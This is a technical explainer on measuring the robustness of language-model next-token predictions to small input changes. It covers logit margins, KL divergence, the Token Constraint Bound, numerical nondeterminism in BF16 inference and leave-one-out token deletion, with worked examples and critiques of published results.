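# Measuring how robust a language model's next-token prediction is to small changes in its input

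## The next-token decision and the ways to disturb it

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a sentence, it repeatedly adds one token to the text and runs again on the longer text. A next-token prediction is robust to the extent that the model's choice stays the same when its input changes slightly. Researchers measure this by deleting tokens, swapping them, or slightly changing the numbers that represent them inside the model, and the results do not always agree.

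Small changes to the input can matter a good deal. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 76%, and the order of the examples in a prompt moved it anywhere between 54% and 93%. The problem persists in better models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, lost about as much accuracy as openly available models when the testers altered words or added context. Padding around the prompt did it less harm. Paraphrases written by another language model did fairly little harm to any of the models, and sometimes raised the open models' scores.

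### From prompt to next token

When a language model is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The last layer's output at the last position is the final hidden state, h. The prompt affects the choice of the next token only through this vector.

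The output layer holds a vector wᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, and the token's logit, its raw score, is the product zᵢ = wᵢ · h. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits.

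Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2.0 for "Paris", 1.2 for "France" and −1.6 for "Rome". Their exponentials are 7.39, 3.32 and 0.20, and dividing each by their sum, 10.91, gives probabilities of 0.677, 0.304 and 0.019. "Paris" is the top token and "France" the runner-up. The logit margin between them is only 0.8, which makes "Paris" about 2.2 times as likely. In the name-prediction task that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines, the model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one by about 3.5 on average, a margin that corresponds to a probability ratio of about 33 to 1.

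The decoding settings determine how a token is chosen from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the top token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would produce "France" in roughly 30% of runs even with no perturbation. A flip therefore means a change in the top token, not in the sampled token. Apart from numerical noise, the top token changes only when something upstream has changed.

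### Where a perturbation can enter

The most familiar way to disturb the prediction is to edit the text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) misspelled "first" as "firsdt", replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours, dropped words and substituted synonyms. BERT, a 2018 language model they had fine-tuned to sort questions by type, scored 90.4 on clean questions and 76.1 after the keyboard-neighbour edits. Some edits are invisible to a reader. The catalogue in *perturber* (2026) includes hidden characters that split a word into extra tokens, and look-alike letters that make a word look the same on screen but give the model entirely different tokens. It also lists twelve cases in which an edit a real user might plausibly make turned a model's answer into a wrong one.

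Because one keystroke is not one token, comparisons between kinds of edit can easily mislead. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed 5% of the characters in passages given to GPT-2, and in a separate run 5% of the tokens. They scored how much the model's generated text changed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Character edits scored 0.544 and token edits 0.179. But the two runs disturbed very different amounts of text, since a five-letter word has about a 23% chance of damage if each character has a 5% chance of replacement. The scores therefore don't by themselves show that models tolerate wrong words better than typos.

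Perturbations of the token sequence change the tokens directly, without going through the tokeniser. One can delete a token, replace it with another, or shuffle a few neighbouring tokens. One can also split the same text into different tokens, a perturbation that *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) examines.

One can also change the input inside the model by adding a small vector to a token's embedding. The result usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so no user could type it. This is mathematically useful because embeddings vary continuously, so distances and derivatives have a meaning that they lack for words.

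Finally, one can change an internal state while the model is running. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of some component, and writes it over the same component's output during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the logits then move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method in detail. Researchers mainly use patching to locate where in a model a computation happens. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead consider small changes to the final hidden state, the last point before the output layer, to measure how stable the prediction is there.

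Results depend on where the disturbance enters the model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the subject of factual prompts either by adding large random noise to its embeddings or by swapping in another subject. They then restored the clean activations of a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. The largest effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, and a clear peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL almost disappeared with swapping. They suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noised embeddings are so unlike anything from training that the model's usual mechanisms break. A model may therefore appear fragile partly because the disturbed input was so unusual.

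### Attribution, sensitivity and robustness

How much a prediction depends on its input can refer to any of three quantities. Attribution is how much each input token contributed to the score, such as how much of the score for "Paris" is due to "Eiffel". Sensitivity is the rate at which the score moves when "Eiffel" changes slightly. Robustness, in the sense of an adversarial margin, is the size of the smallest change that makes another token the top prediction.

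Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to distinguish attribution from sensitivity. Capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The total is much more sensitive to the second investment, where an extra dollar returns $10 rather than $1.05. But the first investment contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. Which investment ranks higher depends on whether the question is where to put the next dollar (sensitivity) or where the total came from (attribution).

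Measuring robustness also requires a threshold at which the decision changes. Suppose it changes if the capital falls below $110,000, which leaves $5,000 to spare. Taking about $500 out of the second investment would be enough to change the decision, while the first would have to lose about $4,760. If both amounts can change, the smallest change that reaches the threshold, measured by Euclidean distance, is 5,000 / √(1.05² + 10²), or about $497. In a linear model like this one, robustness is the margin divided by the sensitivity. A prediction can be fragile because its margin is small or because its sensitivity is high, and an attribution score doesn't reveal either one.

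Attribution, sensitivity and adversarial margin can be told apart by their units. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out, an attribution has the units of the output, and a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input. An adversarial margin has the units of the input. For a language model, these might be logits, logits per unit of embedding distance, and embedding distance, respectively.

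In a nonlinear network, the output can be entirely attributable to an input to which it has zero sensitivity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope, and therefore the sensitivity, is zero, but the output is 1 only because of x and would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, a token can have a near-zero gradient even though removing it has a decisive effect on the prediction.

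Bau Lab's course page *Week 7* describes the usual removal procedure as deleting or masking each token in turn and recording how much the output's probability drops. It warns that the remaining text may be unnatural. Some of the drop may then come from the gap in the sentence rather than from the loss of the token's content.

### Average case and worst case

Robustness to a disturbance of size r depends on how the disturbance is chosen. Average-case robustness is robustness to random or naturally occurring disturbances, while worst-case robustness is robustness to the most damaging disturbance of the permitted size. The two can differ greatly in spaces with many dimensions.

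A linear decision shows why random noise does less damage than a worst-case perturbation of the same size. Let the margin be w·x + b, where x has d dimensions. A step of length r directly against w lowers the margin by r‖w‖. A random step of the same length typically has a component of only about r/√d along w, so it shifts the margin by about r‖w‖/√d. Random noise therefore has to be roughly √d times as large to do the same damage. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this scaling for linear classifiers, up to constants. A prompt of 20 tokens with embeddings of 768 numbers has 15,360 dimensions, for which √d is about 124. Language models are not linear, so this figure should not be taken literally for them, but it explains how a prediction can survive large random noise and still change under a tiny perturbation in the right direction. *Robustness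 of classifiers* (2016) also describes a middle case, called semi-random, in which the search for the worst perturbation covers only a randomly chosen part of the space.

The same gap appears with real tokens. Chan and colleagues picked positions in a text at random, used gradients to shortlist 50 potentially damaging replacements for each, tried them all and kept the worst. These replacements disrupted the output more than random tokens in the same positions did in all six models they tested, which were versions of GPT-2 and small Qwen2.5 models. Since the positions were random and the shortlist was short, a still worse edit may well exist, so this kind of search can prove that a prediction is fragile but not that it is robust.

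Moradi and Samwald object that worst-case edits seldom occur in ordinary use. They are surely right that natural noise is the better test for estimating how often customers' typos will spoil an answer. But their objection is not convincing when someone is trying to break the system, or when an engineer wants a guarantee, which an average over random edits can't provide, however many edits it includes.

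### Scoring a changed prediction

After running the model on the original and perturbed inputs, we score the difference between its outputs. Let t be the top token for the original input, and let a prime mark values after the perturbation.

- The change in log-probability is log p′ₜ − log pₜ.
- The change in logit margin is m′ − m, where m = zₜ − max zⱼ over all other tokens j. The token t stays fixed, so a negative m′ means that another token has overtaken it.
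- The KL divergence of the original distribution from the perturbed one is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ), in nats when the logarithm is natural. It covers the whole vocabulary and is zero only if nothing changed.
- A flip is a yes or a no: either the top token changed or it did not.

Three perturbations of the "Paris" example pull these scores apart.

| Logits (Paris, France, Rome) | Probabilities | Change in log-probability of "Paris" | Margin of "Paris" | KL divergence (nats) | Flip |
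|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.2, −1.6 (original) | 0.677, 0.304, 0.019 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | no |
| 1.5, 1.7, −1.6 | 0.441, 0.539, 0.020 | −0.43 | −0.2 | 0.11 | yes |
| 6.0, 1.2, −1.6 | 0.991, 0.008, 0.0005 | +0.38 | 4.8 | 0.91 | no |
| 2.0, 1.2, 1.9 | 0.425, 0.191, 0.384 | −0.47 | 0.1 | 0.40 | no |

Moving the logits to 1.5, 1.7 and −1.6 flips the choice with a divergence of only 0.11 nats. Raising "Paris" to 6.0 produces a divergence about eight times as large, 0.91 nats, but only strengthens the original choice. Most of this divergence comes from "France", whose probability falls from 0.304 to 0.008. Using KL divergence to detect changed decisions would therefore flag the wrong perturbation. KL divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison, and exchanging the two distributions in the formula reduces the 0.91 to 0.35.

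KL divergence also shrinks faster than the other scores as perturbations get smaller. It has its minimum, zero, at the unperturbed input, so for small changes it grows with the square of their size. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Jacobian Scopes*. Moving the logits only halfway towards the flip, to 1.75, 1.45 and −1.6, reduces the margin by half as much as the full change but produces about a quarter of the divergence, 0.028 nats.

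Log-probability can be misleading. In the last row of the table, "Paris" loses more of it than in the row with the flip, yet still wins because the loss went to a token that started far behind. Log-probability also has a ceiling. With "Paris" already at a probability of 0.991, raising its logit by another 4 would add less than 0.01 to its log-probability. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation. Plain probabilities are even less consistent. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

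The margin does not saturate, and in the last row it shows that "Rome" comes within 0.1 of the top token. It shows this only because it is defined against the strongest rival. Measured against "France" alone, it would still be 0.8. A margin can shrink because the top token's logit fell or because a rival's rose, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well.

A flip is the easiest score to explain, but it is also the coarsest, because it gives the same value to a near miss and to no effect at all. A flip also isn't always a mistake. For example, "France" is a good answer to where the Eiffel Tower is. And when Moradi and Samwald changed a question to "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?", the correct answer changed too.

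Measurements on real models disagree in much the same way. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens or words in GPT-2's input, the generated text changed by nearly the same amount (0.577 and 0.569), but the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text, was 8.57 for tokens and 7.38 for words. Replacing 50% of characters instead of 30% made the generated text diverge further but lowered the negative log-likelihood. When Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads using swapped-token prompts, they found one of two heads known to work against the right answer by measuring probability, and both by measuring logit difference or KL divergence.

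The right score depends on the question. If a program will act on the top token alone, the flip rate matters most, and reporting the margin beside it shows near misses. For tracing partial effects inside a model, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores, since they take little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most where the scores conflict. That advice suits a choice between two known answers better than it suits translation. When Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues had a model translate a line of Dante with no word-for-word English equivalent, the probability was spread over many openings, each the start of a different phrasing. The top token was close to arbitrary, so a measure of the whole distribution, such as KL divergence, is more informative about a perturbation's effect than a flip between two acceptable first words.

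## How close the output layer is to choosing another token

How easily a prediction flips depends on both its logit margin and its sensitivity. At the output layer we can calculate their combined effect exactly, because each logit is the dot product of the final hidden state and a fixed vector. A short formula gives the smallest change to the hidden state that flips the top token, so no search is needed.

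### The exact distance to a flip

Let t be the top token and j a rival. The gap between their logits is

zₜ − zⱼ = (wₜ − wⱼ) · h

Adding a vector δ to the hidden state changes this gap by (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ. Among all vectors of a given length, the one that closes the gap fastest points in the direction from wₜ to wⱼ. It reduces the gap by ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖ for every unit of its length, so the rival draws level when δ has length (zₜ − zⱼ) / ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖. The top token changes as soon as any rival overtakes it. The adversarial margin in the final hidden state is therefore the smallest of these lengths:

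margin = min over j ≠ t of (zₜ − zⱼ) / ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖

To continue the "Paris" example, let the hidden state be (1, 0.6), and let the output embeddings be (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "France" and (−1, −1) for "Rome". These reproduce the logits of 2.0, 1.2 and −1.6. The logit for "France" is 0.8 below that for "Paris", and the distance between their embeddings is √8 ≈ 2.83, so the hidden state has to move at least 0.8 / 2.83 = 0.28 for the two logits to be equal. For "Rome" the distance is 3.6 / 3.16 = 1.14. The margin is the smaller distance, 0.28. The perturbation of that length that makes the logits equal is (−0.2, 0.2), which moves the hidden state to (0.8, 0.8) and gives both "Paris" and "France" a logit of 1.6.

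The token with the second-highest logit can need a larger change in the hidden state to catch up with the top token than a lower-scoring token does. Suppose the vocabulary also contained "PARIS" in capitals, with an output embedding of (1.8, 0.1). Its logit would be 1.86, only 0.14 below that of "Paris". But because the two embeddings are so similar, almost any change to the hidden state would move both logits by similar amounts, and the hidden state would have to move a distance of 0.63 to make them equal. "France" would still need a smaller change. Checking every other token takes little compute, about as much arithmetic as the output layer itself.

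The formula describes the worst case, in which the perturbation points in the most effective direction. In a model whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, a random perturbation would typically have to be about √4,096 = 64 times as long to make the same rival token's logit equal the top token's. The formula also doesn't show whether any edit to the prompt could move the hidden state that far in the most effective direction. Finding the smallest change to the input embeddings that would make the two logits equal is much harder, because every layer of the model lies between the embeddings and the logits.

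Even at the output layer, there are some perturbations the model cannot produce. Most language models rescale the last layer's vector before computing logits, and h in the formula must be this rescaled vector. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Apart from those constants, every rescaled vector has the same length, so the possible hidden states lie on the surface of a sphere. The smallest change to h that would produce a tie usually moves it off that surface.

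In the example, the hidden state has length 1.17 and the tie at (0.8, 0.8) has length 1.13. If rescaling holds the length at 1.17, the nearest tie the model can produce is (0.825, 0.825), at a distance of 0.285 instead of 0.283. The correction is larger for more distant ties. For a tie between "Paris" and "Rome", the distance rises from 1.14 to 1.46. Ruling out some perturbations can never bring the nearest flip closer, so the simple formula never overestimates the distance to it.

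The units also depend on where the perturbation enters. If the vector is ten times as long before rescaling as after it, a perturbation added before rescaling has to be roughly ten times as long to have the same effect. A margin at the output layer is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter specifies whether it refers to the vector before or after rescaling.

### The Token Constraint Bound

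In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu and colleagues propose another measure of stability at the output layer, the Token Constraint Bound. It estimates how far the hidden state can move before the output probabilities as a whole change by more than a chosen tolerance ε.

The derivation starts from the softmax. Raising a token's own logit raises its probability at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and raising another token's logit lowers it at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Since each logit is wⱼ · h, the chain rule combines these rates into a single expression for the effect of the hidden state:

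∂pᵢ/∂h = pᵢ(wᵢ − μ), where μ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ

The vector μ is the probability-weighted average of the output embeddings. A step in the hidden state raises a token's probability if the token's embedding lies further along the direction of the step than μ does.

Stacking these derivatives, one row per token, gives a matrix J. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖J‖ = √(Σᵢ pᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

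For a small step δ, the probabilities change by approximately Jδ, a vector whose length is at most ‖J‖‖δ‖. Keeping that product below the tolerance requires a step no longer than ε / ‖J‖, which is the Token Constraint Bound:

TCB = ε / √(Σᵢ pᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

In the example, the average embedding is (1.34, 0.59). The terms in the sum are 0.362 for "Paris", 0.349 for "France" and 0.003 for "Rome". "Rome" lies farthest from the average, but its term is small because its probability, 0.019, is squared. The sum is 0.714 and its square root is 0.845. Liu and colleagues set the tolerance to 1 in all their experiments, which gives a bound of 1 / 0.845 = 1.18 here, about four times the true distance to a flip.

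The bound is so high largely because a tolerance of 1 is extremely loose. Two probability distributions can be at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart by this measure. If the probability of "France" rose to 1, the distribution would move by only 0.97, which is still within tolerance. Liu and colleagues explain that they care about relative values. This partly justifies their choice, since changing the tolerance multiplies every bound by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of prompts.

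A tolerance based on the model's choice of token would differ from prompt to prompt. For two probabilities to become equal, the distribution has to move by at least their difference divided by √2. For "Paris" and "France", this is 0.373 / √2 = 0.264. Using 0.264 as the tolerance lowers the bound to 0.31, still slightly above the true distance of 0.28.

The remaining excess comes from treating the softmax as linear. According to the derivative, the step of 0.283 that produces the tie should change the probabilities by at most 0.845 × 0.283 = 0.239, but they change by 0.264. So the Token Constraint Bound is an estimate that becomes accurate for very small steps, and a real perturbation can exceed it.

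### Flat and peaked predictions

The formula for the bound contains no comparison between the top token and its rivals. It can therefore be high when the top token has no lead at all. The clearest case is a tie between V tokens, each with probability 1/V and each with its output embedding at the same distance r from the average. The sum then has V equal terms of r²/V², which add up to r²/V, so that

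TCB = ε√V / r

The bound grows with the square root of the number of tied tokens, even though the logit margin is zero and the slightest change in the logits is enough to change the top token. With thousands of candidates, each probability is tiny, and any change to it is also tiny in absolute terms.

Liu and colleagues describe how widely a prediction spreads its probability by the effective vocabulary size:

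V_eff = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

This measure equals V when V tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token has all the probability. In the "Paris" example it is 1.8, because "Paris" and "France" split nearly all the probability unevenly.

The table compares the measures for some simple predictions. In each, the output embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the tolerance is 1.

| Prediction | Logit margin | Effective vocabulary size | Token Constraint Bound | True distance to a flip |
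|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens, tied | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 100 tokens, tied | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 10,000 tokens, tied | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 tokens, margin of 2 | 2 | 1.27 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 tokens, margin of 5 | 5 | 1.01 | 75 | 3.5 |

A tie between 10,000 tokens gets a higher bound than a prediction with a probability of 99.3%, even though the top token is more likely to change when there is a tie.

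For real vocabularies, Liu and colleagues derive the same square-root law with a rougher argument. They treat the entries of the output embeddings as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and they ignore that the probabilities depend on those entries. When the probabilities are spread over many tokens, the bound is then approximately ε√(V_eff / dσ²), where d is the length of the hidden state. They acknowledge that trained embeddings have structure that this model leaves out.

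When one token has nearly all the probability, the bound grows roughly exponentially with the logit margin, while the true distance grows only in proportion to it. In the table, raising the margin from 2 to 5 multiplies the true distance by 2.5 and the bound by about 16. Liu and colleagues' simplified formula for this case has a small error. They drop the top token's own term as negligible, but with a single rival token that term equals the rival's, so the formula overstates the bound by a factor of √2. Their conclusion that the bound rises steeply with the margin is still correct.

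### Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B

Liu and colleagues tested the bound on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. They first measured how the bound correlates with simpler quantities on two sets of prompts based on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. One set contained 309 varied prompts, and the other contained 360 prompts that they had modified to make the model confident.

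| Correlation between | Varied prompts | Confident prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Token Constraint Bound and effective vocabulary size | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Token Constraint Bound and logit margin | −0.40 | 0.62 |
| Logit margin and effective vocabulary size | −0.41 | −0.60 |

On the varied prompts, the bound measured little more than how flat the distribution was. It also tended to be higher where the top token's margin was smaller. This correlation was −0.40, which is substantial, although the paper's appendix describes it as near zero. A measure of how safe the top token is should instead rise with the margin, as the bound did among confident predictions. It seems reasonable to use the bound to compare confident predictions with one another, but risky to use it on a mix of confident and uncertain ones, where a high value can come from either a near-certain prediction or a nearly flat distribution.

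Unlike the probabilities alone, the bound takes into account the distances between output embeddings. To isolate this effect, Liu and colleagues took the ten strongest competing tokens for each prompt and moved their output embeddings halfway towards that of the top token or, in a separate version, away from it by the same amount. They kept the hidden state and the probabilities fixed in the calculation. As they had predicted, the bound was highest with the embeddings moved closer, lower with the original embeddings and lowest with the embeddings moved away. This order held for 90% of prompts overall, 95% of those with an effective vocabulary size below 20 and 80% of those with one above 100.

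This experiment is mostly a check on the algebra. If every rival moved halfway towards the top token, every distance in the formula would halve and the bound would exactly double. The exceptions can arise only because the other tokens don't move, and those tokens matter more when the distribution is flat. The exact margin responds in the same way, since halving ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖ at a fixed logit gap doubles the distance to a flip. So the experiment is a good reason to take embedding geometry into account, but not to prefer the Token Constraint Bound to the exact margin.

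Liu and colleagues also tried eight versions of a prompt for one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In the problem, Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and has earned $60 from trimming 12 trees. The task is to find the average number of branches he trimmed per tree, which is 20. The model answered correctly with the baseline prompt, which contained worked examples that used algebra. The other seven versions added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, and the model got all of them wrong.

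| Prompt | Answer | Token Constraint Bound | Effective vocabulary size | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, algebraic examples | right | 8.20 | 1.54 | 3.25 |
| Irrelevant remark added | wrong | 46.97 | 1.04 | 5.23 |
| Remark, told to think step by step | wrong | 10.95 | 1.44 | 2.09 |
| Remark, told it is a brilliant mathematician | wrong | 62.14 | 1.03 | 5.98 |
| Remark, told to set up equations | wrong | 10.38 | 1.33 | 3.62 |
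| Remark, told to set up equations, near-identical example | wrong | 103.87 | 1.02 | 5.55 |
| Remark, told to set up equations, no examples | wrong | 49,450.23 | 1.00 | 11.29 |
| Remark, told to use formal notation | wrong | 58.28 | 1.04 | 5.32 |

The only correct answer had the lowest bound of the eight, and the most stable answer was wrong. Stability and correctness are different properties, and Liu and colleagues treat them as such when presenting the result. Where they took the measurement may partly explain it. On GSM8K, they typically computed the bound just before the first digit of the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. If the reasoning has already reached a wrong number, the model can easily predict that number by copying it. A high bound at that point is weak evidence about whether a small change to the question would have led to different reasoning.

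The value of 49,450 is about 6,000 times the baseline's bound, but the logit margin is only about 3.5 times as large. If the rival tokens' embeddings lie at similar distances in the two cases, the true distance to a flip also grew only about 3.5-fold. A single value this large would dominate an average over many prompts.

Another result fits poorly with the paper's hypothesis that good context makes predictions more stable. Liu and colleagues took 16 text openings that varied in how close their meaning was to a target opening's, and computed the bound for the first token the model generated after each. The bound rose almost linearly as the meaning moved away from the target (R² = 0.91) and was highest for the least relevant opening. Flatter predictions after less relevant openings would produce this pattern, but the published plots don't show whether this is the cause.

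The paper's case for using the bound to improve prompts is weaker than its derivation of the bound. In one table, worst-case accuracy on ambiguous MMLU questions rises from 0.15 to 0.30 after Liu and colleagues revised the prompts with the bound in mind. But the paper calls this table "illustrative of observed trends", so its figures are not safe to quote as measurements. In a separate comparison, prompts chosen with the help of the bound reached a worst-case accuracy of 0.65, against 0.40 for prompts chosen to make the right answer more probable. The average bounds in that comparison run from 15 to 36, while those in the illustrative table run from about 770 to 6,600, and the two ranges are hard to reconcile. The revision targeted both accuracy and the bound, so neither table shows how much the bound contributed.

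### Near ties and numerical noise

The exact margin assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the small numbers to 1.0 one at a time leaves the total at 1.0, because each result rounds back down. Adding them to each other first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078.

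A difference of this size can decide a near tie. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs of a model on the same question that diverged at a single token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit margin of 0.125, the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. One rounding step in one logit seems to have separated the two runs.

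Yuan and colleagues measured how often such divergences occur. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding under 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, over 90% of the answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format.

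The same model's accuracy also varied across set-ups. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, it was 1.7 points in BF16. A long answer has many more chances for a near tie, so 90% of answers can diverge even when each token is very unlikely to flip.

Rounding gives the same result every time if the additions happen in the same order. In a test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and produced identical bits each time. The results change when the order of the additions changes, which happens on a shared server when other users' requests alter the batch. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that nearly all language-model services give inconsistent outputs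 mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get two different top tokens.

In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect of this noise at positions in GSM8K solutions where the two most likely tokens had a logit margin below 1.0, which means their log-probabilities differed by less than 1.0. "Paris", with its margin of 0.8, would have qualified. At each position, Matteson had the model continue several times from its original token and several times from the strongest alternative, then compared how often each token led to a correct solution.

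Rerunning the same batch of requests with the same random seeds changed the outcome of this comparison at 9% to 23% of positions, depending on the model and settings. The count excludes positions where the choice of token never made a difference. In the main configuration, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure was 15.1%, and it rose to 33.8% when Matteson cleared the intermediate results that the model had stored while writing and had it reprocess the same text from the beginning. The text and the model were the same in both cases, and only the way the arithmetic was carried out differed.

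These percentages describe whole solutions, not how often the next token flips, and most of the changes were comparisons that moved between "no difference" and "some difference". Reversals, in which the better token became the worse one, occurred at 1.1% of positions on repetition and 3.9% on reprocessing. Matteson's test of 32-token greedy continuations is closer to a flip measurement. The continuations diverged at 7.9% of positions on repetition and 22.8% on reprocessing.

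Matteson also recorded how much the log-probability of the first token in each continuation changed. At nine positions out of ten, it changed by less than 0.004 on repetition and by less than 0.05 on reprocessing. If the top token and the runner-up each shift by 0.05 in opposite directions, the margin between them changes by 0.1. As a rough guide for similar set-ups, numerical noise can change which token ranks first when the margin is 0.05, but not when it is 0.8.

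To confirm the cause, Matteson repeated the main experiment on ten problems with batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 395 positions then gave identical results in every run. The evidence comes from only one type of task on one type of GPU, but because the differences between runs disappeared completely, they are hard to attribute to anything except the arithmetic.

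Numerical noise can flip a model's top token even when the prompt hasn't changed, so flip counts need a baseline. If a perturbation flips 10% of top tokens and rerunning the unperturbed prompts flips 8%, rounding could explain most of the apparent fragility. Matteson recommends that every study of this kind report the result of such a rerun, which takes one extra batch. The rerun has to reproduce the conditions that create the noise. Repeating exactly the same batch on an otherwise idle machine may flip no tokens, whereas deleting or adding tokens changes the shape of the computation as well as the content of the prompt. A fairer rerun puts the original prompts into batches of different sizes.

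The alternative is to remove the noise. FP32 nearly does this, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and running time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it. Batch-invariant kernels also slow the model somewhat, but with them any remaining flip must come from the perturbation.

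## Deleting tokens from the prompt

The simplest way to change a prompt is to leave part of it out. If the model still predicts "Paris" after we delete a word, the prediction did not depend on that word alone. Deletion requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models that return only text. But it takes a lot of compute for long prompts, and it can miss an important word when another word carries the same information.

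### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out measures the effect of each token separately:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the top token, t, and its score.
2. Delete one token, keep all the others, and run the model again.
3. Subtract the new score of t from the original score.
4. Put the token back and repeat with the next one.

In symbols, the score of token i is

LOOᵢ = s(x) − s(x without token i)

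where s can be the probability of t, its log-probability or its logit margin. A positive value means that the token supported the prediction, and a negative value means that the prediction is stronger without it.

Deleting each token in turn from a prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 runs, including one on the full prompt. The runs are independent, so a GPU can process many of them in one batch. Deleting a token leaves the internal states of earlier tokens unchanged, because each state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Reusing those states saves roughly half the computation on average.

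Suppose that deleting words from "The Eiffel Tower is in" produces the following logits (the numbers are invented).

| Deleted word | Logits (Paris, France, Rome) | Drop in log-probability of "Paris" | Margin of "Paris" | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0, 1.2, −1.6 | 0 | 0.8 | no |
| The | 1.9, 1.2, −1.6 | 0.03 | 0.7 | no |
| Eiffel | 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.76 | −0.4 | yes |
| Tower | 1.8, 1.3, −1.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 | no |
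| is | 2.1, 1.1, −1.6 | −0.06 | 1.0 | no |

Both scores rank "Eiffel" first, but only the margin shows that its deletion flips the prediction. Deleting "is" makes "Paris" slightly more likely.

The table omits "in" because deleting it would change the kind of word that should come next. After "The Eiffel Tower is", a model would be more likely to continue with "a" or "the" than with a city. The word "in" would therefore get a high score, although it contains no information about which city is correct. Leave-one-out can't distinguish the words that determine the answer from those that determine the grammar of the question. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues partly avoid this problem in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025) by excluding punctuation and fixed prompt templates from scoring.

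### What to put in the gap

An experimenter can delete a token in several ways, and each makes the input unusual in a different respect.

| Way to delete | Positions of later tokens | What is unusual about the new input |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the token out | Shift by one | Words that don't belong together become neighbours |
| Put a neutral token in its place | Unchanged | The replacement has an effect of its own |
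| Set its embedding to zero | Unchanged | No token in the vocabulary has this embedding |
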